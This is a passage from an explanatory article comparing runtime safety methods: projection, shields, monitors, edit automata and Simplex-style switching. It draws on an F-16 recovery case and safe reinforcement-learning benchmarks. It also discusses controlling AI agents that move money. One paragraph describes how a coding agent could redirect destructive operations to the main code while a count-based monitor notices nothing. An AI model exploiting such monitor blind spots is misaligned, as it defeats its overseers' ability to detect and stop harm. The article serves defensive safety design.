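The supervisor can never loosen a threshold, so an attacker can't manipulate it into doing so. However, after a series of false alarms, only a person can directly restore the agent's freedom. That seems reasonable for an agent that moves money, but is probably too strict for one that sorts photographs.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Stopping helps only if it happens in time. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that runtime control cannot contain irreversible harm, such as a completed trade, a deleted production database or a payment that has gone out.

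They model such events as arriving at random at a rate Λ, so the probability of at least one within time T is

1 − e^(−ΛT).

At 1% per day, this is about 26% over 30 days. They conclude that it stays the same regardless of how many monitors there are, how often they check or how much power they have to intervene. Only removing the dangerous action from the agent's reach lowers Λ.

The conclusion depends on an explicit assumption that the event takes no time and that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, not on anything the runtime controller does. It follows directly that the controller can't change the probability. But the assumption doesn't hold for many actual agents.

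If a controller halts the agent after 10 days because of suspicious behaviour, the agent also loses access to the dangerous action, so the 30-day risk would be about 10% instead of 26%. Nagaraj and Lee reply that a controller detects the irreversible event only when it happens. The controller therefore can't prevent the event by reacting to it, but it could still react to earlier warning signs.

Their monitors also receive attempted tool calls and draft orders before these reach a gate that may block them. If the gate can hold an irreversible call until a check is complete, the controller does affect the rate. They classify hard limits applied before an action, such as a stock exchange's maximum order size, as prevention instead of runtime control. Under that definition, projecting a payment onto its limit before sending it is also prevention, even though the filter runs every time the agent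 acts. Their result therefore applies to systems that detect harm and then react, and is little evidence against filters that correct actions before they take effect.

It does give a strong reason to add delays. Nagaraj and Lee accept that runtime control can work if an action stays reversible for longer than it takes to detect and stop it. In their example, a trading agent's monitors check every 0.1 seconds and take about 3.5 seconds on average to detect a violation. By the same formula, monitors that check every 30 seconds would take about 17.5 minutes. Holding each payment for a minute would usually be long enough for the fast monitors but almost useless with the slow ones. The hold should also allow for detections that take longer than average.

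A delay can't help if no monitor measures what is wrong. Nagaraj and Lee describe monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record their targets. If the agent switches from a scratch copy to the main version of the code, the count stays the same, and more monitors of the same kind wouldn't reveal the switch. Similarly, a one-minute hold on the $1,000 payment will save the money only if a person or program checks the account number.

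## How does projection differ from shielding, monitoring and switching?

Consider again the car that is 45 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, and whose controller proposes to coast for a second. Projection replaces coasting with the gentlest safe braking, about 3.6 metres per second squared out of a possible 5. Other runtime methods treat the same proposal differently:

- A monitor reports the danger, but the car coasts unless something else responds.
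- A switching system starts its backup manoeuvre, which here is full braking at 5.
- Random replacement picks any braking strength between 3.6 and 5.
- Action masking offers the controller only that range before it chooses.

Projection changes the command least, but it also leaves the narrowest range of safe commands afterwards. After braking at 3.6, the car must brake fully until it stops. If it instead brakes fully for a second, any braking from about 3.1 to 5 is safe for the next second.

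### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a rule in temporal logic and a rough model of the system's surroundings. Temporal logic describes sequences of events with operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step"). In one example, a valve lets water into a 100-litre tank that must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one-second steps, half of the wear rule is

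G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

This means that whenever an open valve closes, it stays closed for two more steps. In the model, an open valve admits 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out.

A program then solves the problem as a game. At each step, the environment picks a water level that the model allows, and the shield picks a valve setting. The winning region contains the states from which the shield can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. This region is the viability kernel of a system with finitely many states and worst-case disturbances. The shield permits a setting only if every possible next state is in the winning region.

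The tank's game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring the tank to its limit.

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the two versions a pre-shield and a post-shield. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions. A post-shield replaces the controller's choice if it is unsafe, so it also works with a finished controller that cannot choose from a list. The replacement can be any safe action fixed in advance, so the shield needs no measure of distance. If the controller ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

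Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere minimally, meaning that they block an action only if the model allows it to lead to an unavoidable risk of violation. Projection instead minimises the size of each correction, a measure that means little for a valve with only two settings.

In their simulations of grid worlds, a car and the tank, computing a shield took at most about two seconds. The shielded car never hit a wall while learning to drive around a block, but the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, a shield enforced rules about when a submarine must surface, without changing how well the learner played.

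The guarantee holds only while the surroundings behave as the model allows. If a faulty valve admitted 3 litres per second, opening it at 92 litres could overflow the tank. In their survey and benchmark *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) consider this kind of shield practical only for small, discrete state spaces.

### Monitors and edit automata

A monitor reads a trace, which is the record of states and actions so far, and raises an alarm when the trace breaks a rule. For the valve, it only has to count the seconds since the last change. It can detect a violation without a model of the tank, though predicting an overflow requires one.

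Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that check whether the state has crossed a boundary, monitors that simulate one future path, and monitors that calculate all the states the system might reach under uncertainty. The last kind can give the earliest warning but may raise more false alarms.

Some rules are impossible to monitor in this way. If a rule says only that a pump must start eventually, a monitor can never detect a violation, because the pump could still start after any finite trace. With a deadline of ten seconds, the monitor can raise an alarm if the pump hasn't started by then.

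An edit automaton goes further and changes the sequence of actions. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker introduced the idea in the early 2000s to enforce security policies on software. The automaton reads each action a program attempts and can pass it on, suppress it or insert another action. Suppose an AI agent may delete a file only after backing it up. If the agent tries to delete the file without a backup, the automaton can insert the backup before the deletion.

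The automaton can also hold an action until a later one makes it acceptable. For a transfer between two accounts, it can hold the withdrawal until the agent requests the matching deposit, then issue both. This avoids stopping the agent between the two steps, when the money is in neither account. However, the method fails if the agent waits for confirmation of the withdrawal before requesting the deposit.

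Projection has no natural way to make these changes. It can reduce the size of a withdrawal, but the problem here is the order of the actions.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture combines a main controller with a simpler backup controller, a monitor and a switch. In the basic version of the architecture, the monitor calculates the state that the main controller's proposed action would lead to. If that state is in a set that is forward-invariant under the backup controller, the action passes. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

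Switching needs no gradients or optimisation, but its corrections are abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues compared a switching filter with a projection filter based on a control barrier function (CBF) in simulations of a vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle. Both filters allowed similar states. The switching filter jumped from full acceleration to full deceleration, while the projection filter intervened slightly earlier and more gradually. Designers can prevent rapid switching back and forth by keeping the backup controller active until a separate release condition holds.

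Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System), which pulls F-16 fighter jets out of dives, works by switching. The pilot is the main controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path reaches the buffer, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

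In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

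Projection would have been a poor choice here because it would have kept the commands as close as safety allowed to those of an unconscious pilot, which there was no reason to follow. A single, familiar manoeuvre is also easier to verify in advance and for pilots to trust.

A backup manoeuvre can be dangerous at the wrong moment. Auto GCAS therefore does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a system it depends on has failed. Without such checks, a navigation fault could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

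Switching also becomes harder when there are several limits. Suppose an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If each danger has a separate backup, the switch can activate only one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most critical danger first. The aircraft may then avoid the ground but cross the airspace boundary. A projection can satisfy both limits if some available action does.

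### Checking that the backup still works

Model predictive shielding is a version of switching that simulates the backup instead of storing its safe set. Before accepting the main controller's action, it simulates one update interval under the main controller, followed by the backup manoeuvre. The action passes if the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends in a known safe set. If the check fails, the system starts the backup manoeuvre from its current state, where the previous check showed that it works.

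This rule can be too strict. Suppose a car's backup manoeuvre is to pull onto the hard shoulder, but a 60-metre stretch ahead has no shoulder and takes three seconds to cross at 20 metres per second. Model predictive shielding stops the car before the gap, because the car couldn't pull over one step into it. A method called gatekeeper also considers switching to the backup later, so it lets the car continue if the simulated drive across the gap is safe and the car can pull over on the other side.

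Kim and colleagues compare the conditions under which these two methods and the backup CBF leave the main controller alone:

- **Backup CBF:** the proposed action does not shift the simulated backup path towards a violation faster than the filter allows.
- **Model predictive shielding:** the backup works after exactly one update interval.
- **gatekeeper:** the backup works after some interval up to a chosen horizon, and the path until then is safe.

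If the horizon is at least one update interval, gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts. It also accepts every state in the interior of the region where the backup CBF makes no correction, but it may reject states on the region's edge.

Gatekeeper was tested in three simulated studies. In the first, a vehicle had to avoid a disc, and gatekeeper let the main controller operate without intervention over a visibly larger region than the other two methods did. In the second, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup manoeuvre was to hide in a side pocket. In the third, a car's highway lane was clear, but its backup was to cross an occupied lane to reach an empty one. The table gives averages over five runs of the hallway and highway tasks.

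| Task and method | Time main controller was left alone | Reached goal | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway, model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway, gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Highway, backup CBF | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway, model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
| Highway, gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |

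In the hallway, the first two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket, while gatekeeper let it leave once the obstacle had passed. Testing the possible switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time there to 1.30 milliseconds without changing its behaviour.

Both tasks suit gatekeeper, since the backup is sometimes blocked while the main controller's path is clear. The review also shares an author with the method. The theorem is stronger evidence than the five runs, but it depends on accurate predictions of the main controller. gatekeeper's horizon was 10 seconds in the hallway and 6 on the highway. Predicting a simple controller that far ahead is feasible, but predicting a human pilot or a language model is much harder. Model predictive shielding requires predictions of the controller only until the next update.

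### A benchmark of projection, replacement and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways to keep reinforcement learning safe: projection, replacement and masking. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and stabilise a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, counting two versions of PPO, and trained each configuration ten times. All the filters used the same controlled-invariant set, which allowed for bounded disturbances.

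No filtered system broke the safety limits, while unfiltered ones kept breaking them even after their learning had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave a higher average reward and needed fewer interventions than projection or masking.

The methods differed little on the pendulum. With the version of PPO that chose from a finite list of actions, the mean reward over 30 test episodes was −0.07 for masking, −0.09 for random replacement and −0.15 for projection (closer to zero is better). Projection's rewards had a standard deviation of 0.27, so this gap is weak evidence that projection performs worse.

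Projection and random replacement lead the agent to explore different actions during training. If 40% of its proposals exceed a limit, with projection it tries the limit itself 40% of the time, whereas with random replacement those trials are spread across the safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues also found that several projections in a row could leave very few safe actions, as with the car that had to brake fully after its first correction. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation with no solution.

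Penalising unsafe proposals improved both projection and replacement enough to beat the average unfiltered system. Much of projection's disadvantage therefore seems to come from how the policy learns, so the ranking may not hold for a controller that has finished training. In a real car, it would also be hard to justify a random braking command when a gentler one was available.

Masking is simplest when the actions form a finite list. It then works on actions the way constrained decoding works on tokens. It is therefore a KL projection of the controller's probability distribution, although it does not project individual actions.

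For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues scaled the full range of actions down to the safe range. If the full range is −1 to 1 and the safe range is −0.4 to 0.4, a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A safe proposal of 0.3 also changes, to 0.12, whereas projection would leave it unchanged. Their formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, and it gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

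### The methods side by side

| Method | Needed beforehand | What changes | Actions | When no safe action is near | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Admissible set and distance | The action, as little as possible | Mainly continuous | Large correction; fallback if the set is empty | Safety, if the set is controlled-invariant and the model is right |
| Masking or pre-shield | Way to find the safe actions | The choices offered | Mainly discrete | Offers distant safe actions | Safety, if some safe action always exists and the model is right |
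| Replacement or post-shield | Safety test and a safe action for each state | The whole action | Either | Uses the replacement, however different | Same as masking |
| Monitor | Rule, plus a model for prediction | Nothing | Either | Raises an alarm | At most detection |
| Edit automaton | Rule about sequences | Which actions happen, and when | Discrete | Suppresses the action or inserts others | Permitted sequences, if it controls all relevant actions |
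| Simplex | Backup controller and its safe set | Which controller acts | Either | Runs the backup | Safety from states where the backup works |
| Model predictive shielding | Backup, final safe set and model | Which controller acts | Either | Runs the backup | Safety, if the first check passes and the model is right |
| gatekeeper | The same, plus a prediction of the main controller | Which controller acts, and when | Either | Continues if a later switch is safe, otherwise runs the backup | Same, if the prediction is also right |

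The terms used in the literature do not follow these divisions. Hobbs and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning researchers often call any runtime safety mechanism used in training a shield. By that usage, even a CBF filter that projects actions is a shield. Krasowski and colleagues classify the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues as replacement, although its pre-shield version is a form of masking. The meaning of "runtime assurance" also varies. Hobbs and colleagues use it to include projection, but ASTM's first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft was based on Simplex. A later version allows other kinds of filter.

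### Choosing and combining methods

Projection is the natural choice when actions are continuous, the main controller is usually nearly right, and engineers can calculate a good admissible set. One example is a robot arm that moves slightly too fast. Krasowski and colleagues do not generally recommend projection for reinforcement learning, but they say it may be best where a control barrier function or predictive controller already exists.

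If the actions are separate options, such as tools an agent may call, masking avoids having to invent a distance between them. Rules about order or timing need a shield or an edit automaton. Switching is better when the main controller may have failed completely and a simple manoeuvre is reliably safe. A monitor is enough only if someone can respond in time.

Sometimes none of these methods is worthwhile. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller that engineers can verify directly would be enough. A filter adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in.

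Combining methods can address some of projection's weaknesses. If a backup takes over only when the projection has no solution, it may start too late to work. A safer design checks every projected action before applying it, by simulating the backup from the state that would follow. If the check fails, the system runs the backup immediately instead.

A backup check that used the correct braking value would have stopped the car in time when its filter assumed 8 instead of 5. At 20 metres per second, the check would take over about 40 metres from the wall, before the car reached the filter's limit of 25 metres. The guarantee then depends on the check, while the projection still makes most corrections gentle.

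The backup controller need not be trustworthy if a verified program checks its plans. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which a neural network proposes an escape path and a monitor tests it. If the network later fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last path that passed.

Different methods can also work at different levels. In an autonomous car, a shield could allow or block a lane change, and a projection could then limit the steering. A monitor could raise an alarm if the car's measured braking is weaker than both methods assume. The monitor should use separate sensors where possible, because a shared faulty speed sensor could give it and the projection the same wrong speed.
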